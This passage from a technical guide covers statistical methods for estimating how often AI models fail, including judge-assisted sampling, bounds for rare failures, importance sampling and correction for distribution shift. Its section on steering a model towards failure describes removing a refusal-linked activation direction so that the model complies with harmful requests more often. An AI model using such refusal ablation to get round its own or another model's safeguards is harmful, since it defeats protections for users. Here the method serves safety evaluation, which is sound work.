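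Kim considers two strata of 500 outputs each, in which the judge predicts human ratings well in one (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (ρ² = 0.3). The smallest allocation that matches the precision of 200 plain labels is 94 labels, with 33 in the well-predicted stratum and 61 in the other. An allocation of 150 and 45 also reaches the target, but it takes 195 labels because it puts most of them where the judge is already reliable. Kim's variance formula implies that uniform sampling would need only about 101, so stratification is less valuable than the comparison of 94 with 195 suggests. Across Kim's comparisons, varying the labeling rate between strata saved at most 12.9% of the labels relative to uniform allocation, with ρ² at 0.8 and 0.1. With ρ² at 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%.

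Kim's savings are smaller than the 39% in the running example because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata. They usually don't when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. In the running example, the variance of the label is 23 times larger among flagged outputs than among passed ones, so the two strata need very different labeling rates.

Strata can also follow topics or types of request, with the judge's verdict used inside each. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, start from the observation that a judge may be accurate on questions with one clear answer and poor on open-ended ones. They compute a separate PPI++ estimate in each stratum and add them up:

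θ̂ = Σ wₖ [ average label in k + λₖ × (flag rate among all outputs in k − flag rate among labelled outputs in k) ],

where wₖ is the share of all outputs that belong to stratum k. The evaluator can then give flags a small weight on school chemistry, where nearly all of them are false alarms, and a large weight elsewhere. The labels in different strata are independent, so the variance of the total is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by wₖ². Fisch and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is valid in large samples, and that for an average its variance is then no larger than that of PPI++, even without tuning the weights or the allocation.

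Some of these gains overlap. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated them on data already fully labelled by humans: three sets of human preferences, and 19 systems from AttributedQA, which tests whether a system's answers are supported by the evidence it cites. They divided outputs into ten strata by judge score, labelled a quarter of each stratum and averaged the human labels with no further correction. Sampling without score strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for over half of the AttributedQA systems. With the strata, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because stratifying had already used most of the information about the labels in the scores.

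Liu's team then set unequal labeling rates from the judge's stated probabilities. The mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, by as much as 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by as much as 71.7%. For the system that gained most, all human labels agreed within each of the five lowest strata, so labels were more useful in the other strata. For the system that lost most, the judge gave every answer in the top stratum a probability near 1 of being supported, and the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. Human labelers found only 77% of those answers supported.

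The main danger seems to be an overconfident judge. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while pulling them towards the middle reduced it in 20. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score strata, or fewer when labels are scarce, and labelling the same share of each. This is sensible for preference data but may be too cautious for failure rates of a few percent, where the strata differ much more. An evaluator who has labels from an earlier, similar evaluation can use them to check whether the advice is too cautious for their case.

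An allocation that works well for estimating each model's own rate can also be worse for comparing models. With 250 labels per system, the truly best AttributedQA system ranked first in 97.2% of repeated samples under unequal labeling rates, compared with 99.1% under equal rates. When each system has its own allocation, fewer questions may get labels for both systems in a pair, so less of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Among the closest competitors, though, most of the loss came from larger errors in the individual estimates.

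### Active sampling

Stratified sampling gives all outputs in a group the same probability of being labelled, while active sampling gives each output its own probability, based on a model of how wrong the prediction is likely to be. In *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), the evaluator trains a second model on past labels to predict the size of the residual, scales its predictions into probabilities that fit the labelling budget, and makes a separate random draw for each output to decide whether to label it. The evaluator then uses these probabilities in the doubly robust formula to compute the estimate.

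Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion polls, census records and protein structures, but not with a language-model judge. For two questions about approval of politicians, active sampling needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform sampling with the same predictions. For the relation between age and income in the census data, it needed over 60% fewer. Incomes have no upper limit, so some predictions can be off by far more than others, and choosing which records to label can help more than it does with yes-or-no labels.

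The evaluator can also update both the prediction model and the labelling model as labels arrive. The estimate remains unbiased, even though earlier labels influence which outputs people label next, if the evaluator fixes the prediction and the labelling probability for each output before seeing its label. At step t, the doubly robust formula uses a prediction model fₜ and a labelling probability πₜ that depend only on earlier steps. Given those steps, both are fixed, so the output's expected contribution is θ, whatever the earlier labels were. In large samples, a martingale central limit theorem gives the usual confidence interval, as long as the models stabilize and no single contribution dominates the variance.

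Updating the model helps most when the evaluator starts with almost no labels. Zrnic and Candès trained a model on only ten poll responses, and active sampling with that fixed model did worse than uniform sampling. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, active sampling needed roughly 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

If each output is drawn separately, the number of labels is random. With an expected 500 labels, the actual number would typically be off by about 20, which matters if the budget is a hard limit. Labeling a fixed number of outputs from each stratum avoids this.

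### When judging also costs money

So far the number of judged outputs has been fixed. If the evaluator can generate and judge more of them at a price, the best labelling rate depends on that price as well. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive two policies for this case. The simpler one labels every output with the same probability:

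π = √[ (cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × E(Y − f)² / (Var(Y) − E(Y − f)²) ].

If a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, the calibrated predictions in the running example give π = 4.5%, or one label for every 22 judged outputs. With raw verdicts, the mean squared residual (0.0575) exceeds the variance of the labels (0.0475), so the policy is to drop the judge and label every output.

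The active policy makes the probability of labeling an output proportional to r(X) and always labels outputs whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The evaluator finds the threshold and the scaling factor by a simple numerical search.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and on one AttributedQA system with human labels. For the Arena data, the expensive label was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict such votes. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, the active policy reached a typical error of five points on about 40% of the budget needed with expensive labels alone. When the team estimated the settings by labelling all of the first 200 outputs, both policies still helped, but less.

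Most of that gain came from combining cheap and expensive labels at a good fixed rate. On AttributedQA and the full Arena set, choosing outputs actively added little, because the judge's estimated uncertainty varied little across outputs. It added more after the team removed the middle half of the Arena comparisons by uncertainty, leaving only easy and hard ones. A policy based on the judge's true errors would often have done much better, so the main limitation is the uncertainty estimate. Yes-or-no labels also limit what active choice can add, because a judge that is accurate on nearly all outputs has a similar expected error on nearly all of them.

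### Outputs that nobody could have labelled

If people label only the outputs that the judge flagged, the evaluator can count the correct flags but not the failures that the judge missed. In the running example, people would label the 919 flagged outputs and never see the 105 missed failures. Every passed output has a labelling probability of zero, so no residual from these outputs can enter the correction. If the evaluator counts them as harmless, the estimate averages 4% instead of 5%, and the labels would be the same even if the judge had missed 2,000 failures. Always labelling the 500 most uncertain outputs causes the same problem, because the remaining outputs have no chance of being labelled.

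Very small labeling probabilities are nearly as bad. In the allocation with 87 passed outputs, each label from that group stands for 110 outputs, and each missed failure that people find adds 1.05 points to the estimate. About 38% of such samples contain no missed failure. The estimate is then about 4%, and its interval is narrow, from roughly 3.5% to 4.5%, because the labels from the passed outputs show no variation. The interval looks unusually precise but excludes the true rate.

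The usual remedy is a floor on every labelling probability. Zrnic and Candès mix the selective rule with uniform sampling:

π_mixed = (1 − τ) × π_selective + τ × n/N.

With τ = 0.5, their default for sequential sampling, every output has at least half the probability it would have under uniform sampling. The variance term E[r²/π] is therefore at most twice its value under uniform sampling, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. In the running example, mixing raises the standard error from 0.63 to 0.66 points for the best allocation and lowers it from 1.05 to 0.66 points for the allocation by error rate.

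The measure that Zrnic and Candès use for yes-or-no labels needs this protection. It is proportional to the chance that the more likely answer is wrong, without the square root. Without mixing, it would assign 400 labels to flagged outputs and 100 to passed ones. The standard error would be 0.98 points, about the same as using the labels without a judge. Mixing reduces the standard error to 0.65 points.

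A fixed τ may be too cautious or not cautious enough. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix according to how reliable the uncertainty estimates are, and report that the result is never worse than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, however. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to AttributedQA, it had a lower mean squared error than its own uniform version for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat equal-rate sampling from ten score strata for only four systems. It also exceeded the nominal budget in about 48% of runs.

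### Choices that nobody recorded

An evaluator can also lose track of the true labelling probabilities π without noticing, for example if a reviewer swaps a tedious transcript for a more interesting one or adds a few suspicious cases to the random sample. To prevent this, a program should draw the sample, and the evaluator should store the random seed, every output's probability of being drawn, and the list of outputs drawn, including any that reviewers failed to label.

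Weighting labels by the final number in each stratum can bias the estimate, even if the evaluator has recorded those numbers. Suppose a pilot sample finds no failures in one stratum, so the evaluator labels few more outputs there. The pilot result then keeps most of its influence on the stratum's average. If the pilot had found a failure, the evaluator would have labeled many more outputs, which would have diluted it. Averaging all the labels in the stratum therefore underestimates the failure rate. Liu and colleagues found that pooling pilot and later labels in this way produced biases of up to 1.8 points, and that nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 75% to 91% of the time.

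One of their unbiased alternatives also works for hand-picked transcripts. The evaluator counts the failures among the outputs already labelled, estimates the failures among the remaining outputs from a fresh random sample of them, and adds the two numbers. This is valid however the first group was chosen, because its labels aren't used to estimate failures among the other outputs, but for the same reason those labels add little precision. When a fifth or more of the labels came from a pilot, using the pilot labels this way raised the mean squared error by about 19% compared with a single random draw from the same strata. Labelling fifty hand-picked transcripts among 10,500 outputs would show which of those fifty are failures but leave the uncertainty about the other 10,450 almost unchanged.

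## Estimating rare failures

In the running example, 5% of outputs are failures. The failures that matter most for safety are usually much rarer, so suppose the developer retrains the model and the true rate drops to 0.1%. The judge still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The 10,500 outputs now contain 10 or 11 failures. The judge flags about 533 outputs, of which only 8 are failures. It passes the other 2 or so, along with nearly 10,000 harmless outputs.

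### When the labels contain no failure

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 500 labels contains 0.5 failures on average. With probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, it contains none. The estimated rate θ is then zero, the standard error √(θ(1 − θ)/n) is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The usual interval therefore contains the true rate only when the sample contains at least one failure, so its coverage is 39% instead of 95%. With exactly one failure, the estimate is 0.2% and the interval runs from −0.2% to 0.6%.

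Bootstrap intervals, which an evaluator computes by repeatedly resampling the labelled outputs, collapse in the same way because every resample of 500 non-failures contains no failures. Using the log-odds scale doesn't help either, because the log-odds of zero are undefined.

If the human labels contain no failures, adding the judge's verdicts doesn't help. The failure share is zero among both flagged and passed outputs, so the tuned weight λ and the tuned estimate are also zero. Using the raw verdicts avoids this, but their standard error is 0.95 points, which is more than nine times the failure rate and equal to the standard error from 11 human labels. Even with the best possible weight, the judge adds almost no precision. Only 1.6% of its flags are correct, so ρ² falls to 0.012, and 500 uniformly drawn labels with the judge are as precise as 506 without it. The standard error is 0.14 points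 either way. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests from simulations that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By that rule, this judge is borderline at a 5% failure rate and too poor to use at 0.1%, even though its error rates are the same.

### Exact bounds

An evaluator who finds no failures can still report how high the rate might be. The exact binomial upper bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate at which a sample would contain as few failures as this one, or fewer, only 5% of the time. With no failures among n labels, the bound u solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

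u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 500 labeled responses is a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.60%. With one failure, it is 0.95%. The bound has at least 95% coverage at any sample size and any true rate, as long as the labels are correct and come from independent random draws. Ten responses to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent draws.

FAR.AI's team labelled 200 responses from its two better-defended models and found no confirmed jailbreaks. If those responses are treated as a simple random sample, the result is compatible with a jailbreak rate of up to 1.5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs, for which the upper bound is 0.11%.

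An upper bound on the failure rate cannot show whether a model has improved. Reichherzer's team fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking timing information. Two thousand outputs from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, so both models get the same bound of 0.15%. The team needed a few hundred thousand outputs in total to establish that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

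### Missed failures set the limit

Stratified labelling seems to do much better. The best way to split 500 labels is again 157 flagged and 343 passed outputs, as it was at a failure rate of 5%. The ratio between the two groups is

√(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) : √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity),

which doesn't depend on the failure rate. This split cuts the standard error from 0.14 to 0.09 points and makes the 500 labels worth about 1,235 plain ones.

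That standard error averages over two very different kinds of sample. A sample of 343 passed outputs contains 0.07 missed failures on average, so 93% of samples contain none. In those samples the estimate averages 0.08%, because it counts only the failures the judge caught. In most of the other samples, people find one missed failure, which represents 29 outputs and adds 0.28 percentage points to the estimate. The usual interval would contain the true rate only about 73% of the time, and when it misses, it is almost always too low.

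If none of the 343 labeled passed outputs is a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate among passed outputs is 0.87%. Passed outputs make up 95% of all outputs, so they could contribute up to 0.83 percentage points to the total failure rate. That alone exceeds the 0.60% upper bound on the total rate that 500 random labels would give if none were a failure. This design therefore gives a weaker guarantee than random labeling, even though its standard error is smaller.

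To bound the passed outputs' contribution to the failure rate below 0.1 points, the evaluator needs about 2,840 labels from that group, with no failures among them. With two missed failures among nearly 10,000 passed outputs, a sample of that size would contain at least one 45% of the time, which would raise the bound back to about 0.16 points. A plain random sample needs 2,995 failure-free labels to bound the total failure rate at 0.1%. The judge hardly reduces the labeling needed, because it leaves 95% of the outputs in the group where missed failures could be. The failures that the judge misses therefore limit the bound the evaluator can certify, however many it catches. An estimate of the judge's sensitivity from other data could tighten the bound, but only if the judge is as sensitive on the new model.

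### Evidence on coverage at low rates

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested these intervals on a rare outcome, using 142,404 card transactions of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. They repeatedly labelled 2.5% of the transactions (about 3,560) and computed nominal 95% intervals with five methods.

| How transactions are chosen | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | Labels alone | 92.1% |
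| Uniformly | PPI | 92.1% |
| By model uncertainty | Sequential active inference | 82.0% |
| By model uncertainty | Pro-active inference | 64.6% |
| By model uncertainty | Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |

A uniform sample contains 5.6 frauds on average, and the 92.1% coverage is about what a simple calculation predicts for that average. The usual interval falls below the true rate when the sample contains two frauds or fewer. PPI does no worse than the labels alone, but it uses 3,560 labels here, seven times as many as in the running example.

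The other three methods label uncertain cases more often, and missed failures are a severe problem for them. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these frauds underestimate both the rate and its standard error. All three methods kept every transaction's chance of being labelled at about half the uniform rate or higher, but this floor doesn't make the interval reliable. If each of the 39 frauds had half the uniform chance of being labelled, about 60% of samples would contain none of them. On seven other datasets with more common outcomes, coverage was close to 95%. The team sensibly left the fraud data out of its efficiency comparison, because a narrower interval is not an improvement if it doesn't cover the true rate.

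### Drawing outputs from another model

Every method so far uses labeled outputs from the target model, the one under evaluation. An evaluator who can run a modified version of the model can instead use importance sampling, which means making the model fail more often and then correcting for the change.

Fix a prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes the output x. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws K outputs from a different model, the proposal, which writes x with probability q(x), and computes

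(1/K) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The estimate weights each output x drawn from the proposal q by p(x)/q(x), where p is the target's distribution. An output that the proposal is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the target therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The expected value of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over draws from q is the sum of q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all outputs. The q(x) terms cancel, leaving the sum of h(x) × p(x), which is the target's failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the proposal gives a positive probability to every failure that the target can produce, which is called the support condition.

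Suppose the target fails on one output in 10,000, and the proposal makes each failure 1,000 times as likely, so that it fails on one output in ten. Then 500 draws from the proposal contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001, and the standard error is 13% of the target's failure rate. Sampling directly from the target would take about 556,000 outputs to reach the same precision.

In practice, the proposal makes some failures much more likely and others hardly more likely at all. Suppose half of the target's failures take a form that the proposal produces only once in a million outputs. In 99.95% of studies with 500 draws, none of these failures appear, and the estimate averages 0.005% instead of the true 0.01%. In the remaining 0.05%, a single failure with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to 10%. The average over all studies equals the true rate, but almost every evaluator would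 report half that rate with a narrow interval. Failures that a judge passes cause the same problem in a stratified sample.

### Steering a model towards failure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by changing the target model's internal activations while it writes. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then remove part of that direction at every step. The more they remove, the more often the model complies and the less its outputs resemble the target's. To limit the difference, they can mix the target's probabilities into the proposal for each token (one of the word pieces that a model writes in sequence), or switch to the target after the first few tokens.

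The team chose these settings using a tenth of the requests. It drew outputs from many candidate proposals and kept the candidate that gave the highest weighted log-probability to the outputs the judge had flagged. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. It favours proposals that produce failures in roughly the same relative proportions as the target does.

The study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT without any jailbreak, using that benchmark's own trained judge. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of its answers were judged harmful. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one answer judged harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

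The team also used these 10,000 direct samples per request to check importance sampling. Estimates from 1,000 importance samples mostly agreed with them, and the team reports that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. In a smaller test on leading questions that invite flattery or invented facts, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.

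The check is weakest for the rarest failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and a single one gives almost no information about the rate. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. If a request's true rate is 10⁻⁵, 10,000 samples contain no failures 90% of the time, and otherwise they give an estimate at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore little evidence that estimates below 10⁻⁴ are accurate, but the published estimates go down to 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that low could occur because the target model practically never fails on the request, or because the steered model never wrote the kind of failure that the target model would.

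In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested proposals on events with known probabilities. They trained a change to the model's weights that makes the event more likely while keeping the importance weights stable. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, defined by the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a safety measure has halved the rate.

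Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished outputs whose internal signals suggest that a failure is likely.

### Extrapolating from an amplified model

The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, called ALE, is for developers who have fine-tuned a model to suppress a failure and want to know how rare it has become. Fine-tuning changes the probability of every possible next token. ALE reverses that change and goes further in the same direction:

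log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − constant.

Here u is a possible next token, M is the model before fine-tuning, N is the model after it, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives N, α = 0 gives M, and positive values give models that fail more often than M.

The next step is to choose how far to amplify. Along part of this path, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly, and it flattens when most outputs are failures. To locate the upper end of the linear part without labels, ALE uses how much the outputs at each α differ from those of M as a rough proxy for the failure rate. It then picks a value α* before the curve bends.

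The evaluator then draws about 1,000 outputs at α* and labels them. The share of failures gives the rate P* at that point. ALE gets the slope of the log-rate from the same outputs, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over the failures in the sample, of how fast each one's log-probability grows with α. For one output, this growth rate is the sum over its tokens of

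(log p_M − log p_N for the token written) − (the average of that difference over all possible tokens).

If s is the average for the failures in the sample, the estimated rate at another point β is

P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s).

In the secret-token example, α* is 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from α*, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three. Any bend in the line adds error, and we cannot rule out a bend using measurements at α* alone.

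The same outputs also give an importance-sampling estimate, with p_α* as the proposal. This estimate doesn't depend on a straight-line fit, but it can count only failures that appear in the amplified model's outputs. ALE reports the extrapolated rate and uses the importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check.

Reichherzer's team compared both with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short code expressions and 12 for complete functions from a security benchmark. Extrapolation came within a factor of three for 37 of them, and its typical error was a factor of 1.4. With only 1,024 direct samples per rate, most of the short-expression tests would have produced no failures. When the team used the same number of labels across four values of α and fitted a line through the measured rates, the typical error was a factor of 2.1. All 41 rates had at least five failures in their direct counts,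 so the comparison does not test ALE on rarer failures.

The complete functions show how each estimate fails. The table gives each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal. "Before" and "after" are earlier and later stages of fine-tuning.

| Failure | Direct rate | Failing programs also found in amplified samples | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, after | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
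| File loading, after | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, later still | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption setup, before | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, after | 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Pattern matching, after | 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified model wrote the same failing programs as the target, but it missed by factors of 11 to 77 when the amplified model wrote different ones. The estimate that was 11 times too high had a very wide 95% interval, from 0.19 to 52 times the direct count. The two that were far too low had narrow intervals despite their large errors. The interval in the first row, for example, runs from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. Extrapolation was closer for all three rates, though one of its estimates was still eight times too low. Reliably checking whether the amplified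 model writes the same failing programs as the target requires the large direct count that the method is meant to replace.

Extrapolation is very inaccurate when the amplified model fails too often. On another task, 698 of 1,024 amplified outputs were failures, and the extrapolated rates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, while reweighting was nearly exact. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. The team added this rule after collecting the direct counts for that task, so it still needs testing on new cases.

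Both methods also require access that outside evaluators seldom have. Steering requires the model's weights. ALE does not, but it requires the full next-token probabilities of two versions of the model and a fine-tuning change that affects the failure in question.

### From one prompt to many

Importance sampling over outputs makes failures on a given prompt more common in the sample, but θ is also an average over prompts. If the model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, the failure rate is 0.1%, and steering its outputs on 500 random prompts would probably produce no failures.

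A request's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail on it. Angell and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each request in 25 ways with roughly the same meaning. For the model Phi-4, the estimated failure probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for the worst rewrite of that request. A failure rate estimated from a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use.

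The team also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of prompts exceed τ, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites predicted the other 70% well. But because the split was random, nearly every original request had rewrites on both sides, which made the test much easier than predicting new requests. If no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives a zero probability that any new prompt will, so the problem of zero observed failures remains.

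Searching directly for the rare prompts that trigger failures is also hard. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest events, which makes the estimate zero.

### Adding a correction for judge error

Angell's method and ALE both estimate how often the target model writes an output that the automatic judge would flag. Neither corrects for the judge's errors, so for rare failures the estimate can be very different from the true failure rate. In the file-loading task, all 13 failures in the direct counts for the two later models were programs that loaded the file safely but didn't handle an error that the test provoked. Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that these programs fail the benchmark's security test without showing the vulnerability it is meant to detect. The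 two rates of about 0.01% in the table may therefore be rates of false alarms.

False alarms could also explain part of Angell's results from repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 samples, even if the model never fails. Angell's judge flagged at least one answer from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarm rate on that model is probably about one in 50,000 or lower. The rate could be higher on models that refuse in a different style.

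A residual correction fits easily into importance sampling. The evaluator draws K outputs from the proposal, judges them all, has people label some of them with known probabilities π, and computes

(1/K) Σ wᵢ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ], with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

This is the doubly robust formula with a weight on each output. It is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the proposal meets the support condition and the evaluator fixes f in advance. The best labelling probabilities follow the same rule as before, except that the typical residual is multiplied by the weight. ALE's extrapolation could also use corrected labels, because P* and the slope are computed from averages over labelled outputs.

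The judge's raw verdicts would be a poor choice for f. In the example with a target rate of 0.01%, each failure has a weight of 0.001, but harmless outputs have an average weight of 1.1, because the proposal produces them slightly less often than the target does. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, the uncorrected estimate is about 5%, which is 500 times too high. Correcting it with 500 human labels removes the bias but leaves a standard error of about one percentage point. Ignoring the judge and having people label 500 outputs from the proposal gives the standard error of 0.0013 percentage points calculated earlier. A judge can improve on this only if its score is calibrated separately for outputs with large and small weights, so that a flag on an ordinary refusal adds almost nothing to the estimate.

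Human labels on the proposal's outputs are still unlikely to reveal rare failures that the proposal doesn't make more common. Failures that the judge misses can easily fall into this group, because Angell's team chose its proposal based on the outputs that the judge flagged. If such a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs under both models, 500 labeled outputs will contain no example of it 95% of the time. To bound its rate at 0.01% without relying on the proposal, people would have to label about 30,000 outputs from the target model and find no failure.

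## When labelled outputs come from another population

In importance sampling, the evaluator can calculate the weights because the probability of each output is available under both models. Labels often come from sources for which no such probabilities exist. A developer may have labels from last year's red-teaming exercise but want the failure rate among this month's users. Researchers studying a medical chatbot may have ratings from young crowdworkers but need ratings from older patients. Or an evaluator may want to reuse labels from one model's outputs to evaluate its successor. In these cases, the evaluator has to learn the weights from data.

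### How the two populations can differ

The source is the population that supplied the labels, and the target is the population of interest. Suppose a developer sent reviewers 1,000 outputs from an earlier evaluation. Most were short chats, but current users mostly run long agent tasks. The reviewers also gave up on many of the long transcripts they were sent.

| | Short chats | Long transcripts |
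|---|---|---|
| Share of source outputs | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target outputs | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that reviewers label a source output | 90% | 50% |
| True failure rate | 2% | 10% |

The failure rate in the target population is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.4%. The reviewers labelled 720 short chats and 100 long transcripts, which would contain about 24 failures on average. That is a rate of 3.0%, about a third of the true rate.

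Most of this gap comes from covariate shift, which lowers the rate from 8.4% to 3.6%. Under covariate shift, the mix of features differs between the two populations, but outputs with the same features fail equally often in both. The rest comes from selective non-response. An output's chance of being labelled depends on its features, and the outputs that reviewers skip fail more often.

Features can describe the rater as well as the output. If older people rate replies as unsafe more often than younger people, a young group of raters causes covariate shift even when the replies are the same.

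### What has to stay the same

Reweighting can correct both problems if two conditions hold. The first is that m(X), the share of failures among outputs with features X, is the same in the source and the target, and the same for source outputs with and without a label. This condition can still hold if reviewers abandon transcripts because they are long, as long as length is among the features, but it fails if they abandon transcripts because of the failures in them.

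When m(X) itself changes between populations, Stanford AIMS Lab calls this concept drift and notes that no reweighting of the source can recover the target rate. In AI evaluation it can follow from an update to the model or a new prompt template. It is especially likely when X contains only the judge's verdict. In the running example, 46% of flagged outputs were failures when the overall rate was 5%, but only 1.6% were after retraining had lowered the rate to 0.1%. An evaluator who carried the old 46% over to the retrained model would overstate its failure rate enormously. (The judge's sensitivity and specificity did not change in that example, which is the argument for reusing those instead.)

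The second condition is overlap, which means that every kind of output in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source with a label. If the earlier evaluation had contained no long transcripts, a prediction model would still produce a number for them, but that number would be extrapolated from short chats, with no labels to check it against.

Overlap can be checked from the features. Stability can't, at least without labels from the target.

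### The two-sample estimator

The density ratio ω(X) is the share of target outputs with features X divided by the share of source outputs with those features. In the example it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for short chats and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for long transcripts. Dividing it by the labelling probability π(X) corrects for non-response as well. The full weight is therefore

w(X) = ω(X)/π(X),

which is 0.28 for a labelled short chat and 8 for a labelled long transcript.

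Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, put this weight into a version of the doubly robust formula that uses two separate samples. With N outputs from the target and M from the source, it is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/M) Σ Rⱼ w(Xⱼ) (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)),

where the first sum runs over the target outputs and the second over the source outputs. None of the target outputs needs a human label.

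Suppose the prediction model is useless and gives every output a 5% chance of failure. The average prediction over the target is 5%. The labelled short chats have an average residual of −3 points and the long transcripts one of +5 points, so the correction averages

(720 × 0.28 × (−3) + 100 × 8 × 5)/1,000 = 3.4 points,

and the estimate averages 8.4%, as it should. With perfect knowledge of the two failure rates, the predictions alone would average 8.4% and the correction would average zero.

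Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative. It is 155 for the 820 labels here, because the 100 long transcripts have four fifths of the total weight. Even with the two failure rates known exactly, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 130 target outputs would be as precise without needing weights.

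Milder mismatches reduce the effective sample size much less. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a reasoning benchmark with 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, used to predict performance where the three are equally common. The weights are 5/9 for algebra and 5/3 for the other two, and the effective sample size is 77% of the actual one.

Evaluators often cap large weights to reduce the variance, which brings back some of the bias. In the example, capping the weight of a long transcript at 4 lowers the weighted average of the labels from 8.4% to 7.3%.

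### Learning the weights

Two groups of outputs make the density ratio a matter of counting. Real outputs are pieces of text, and hardly any two are alike. One common solution is to train a classifier to tell source outputs from target outputs. If it gives an output a probability p of coming from the target, the density ratio is

ω(X) = p/(1 − p) × M/N.

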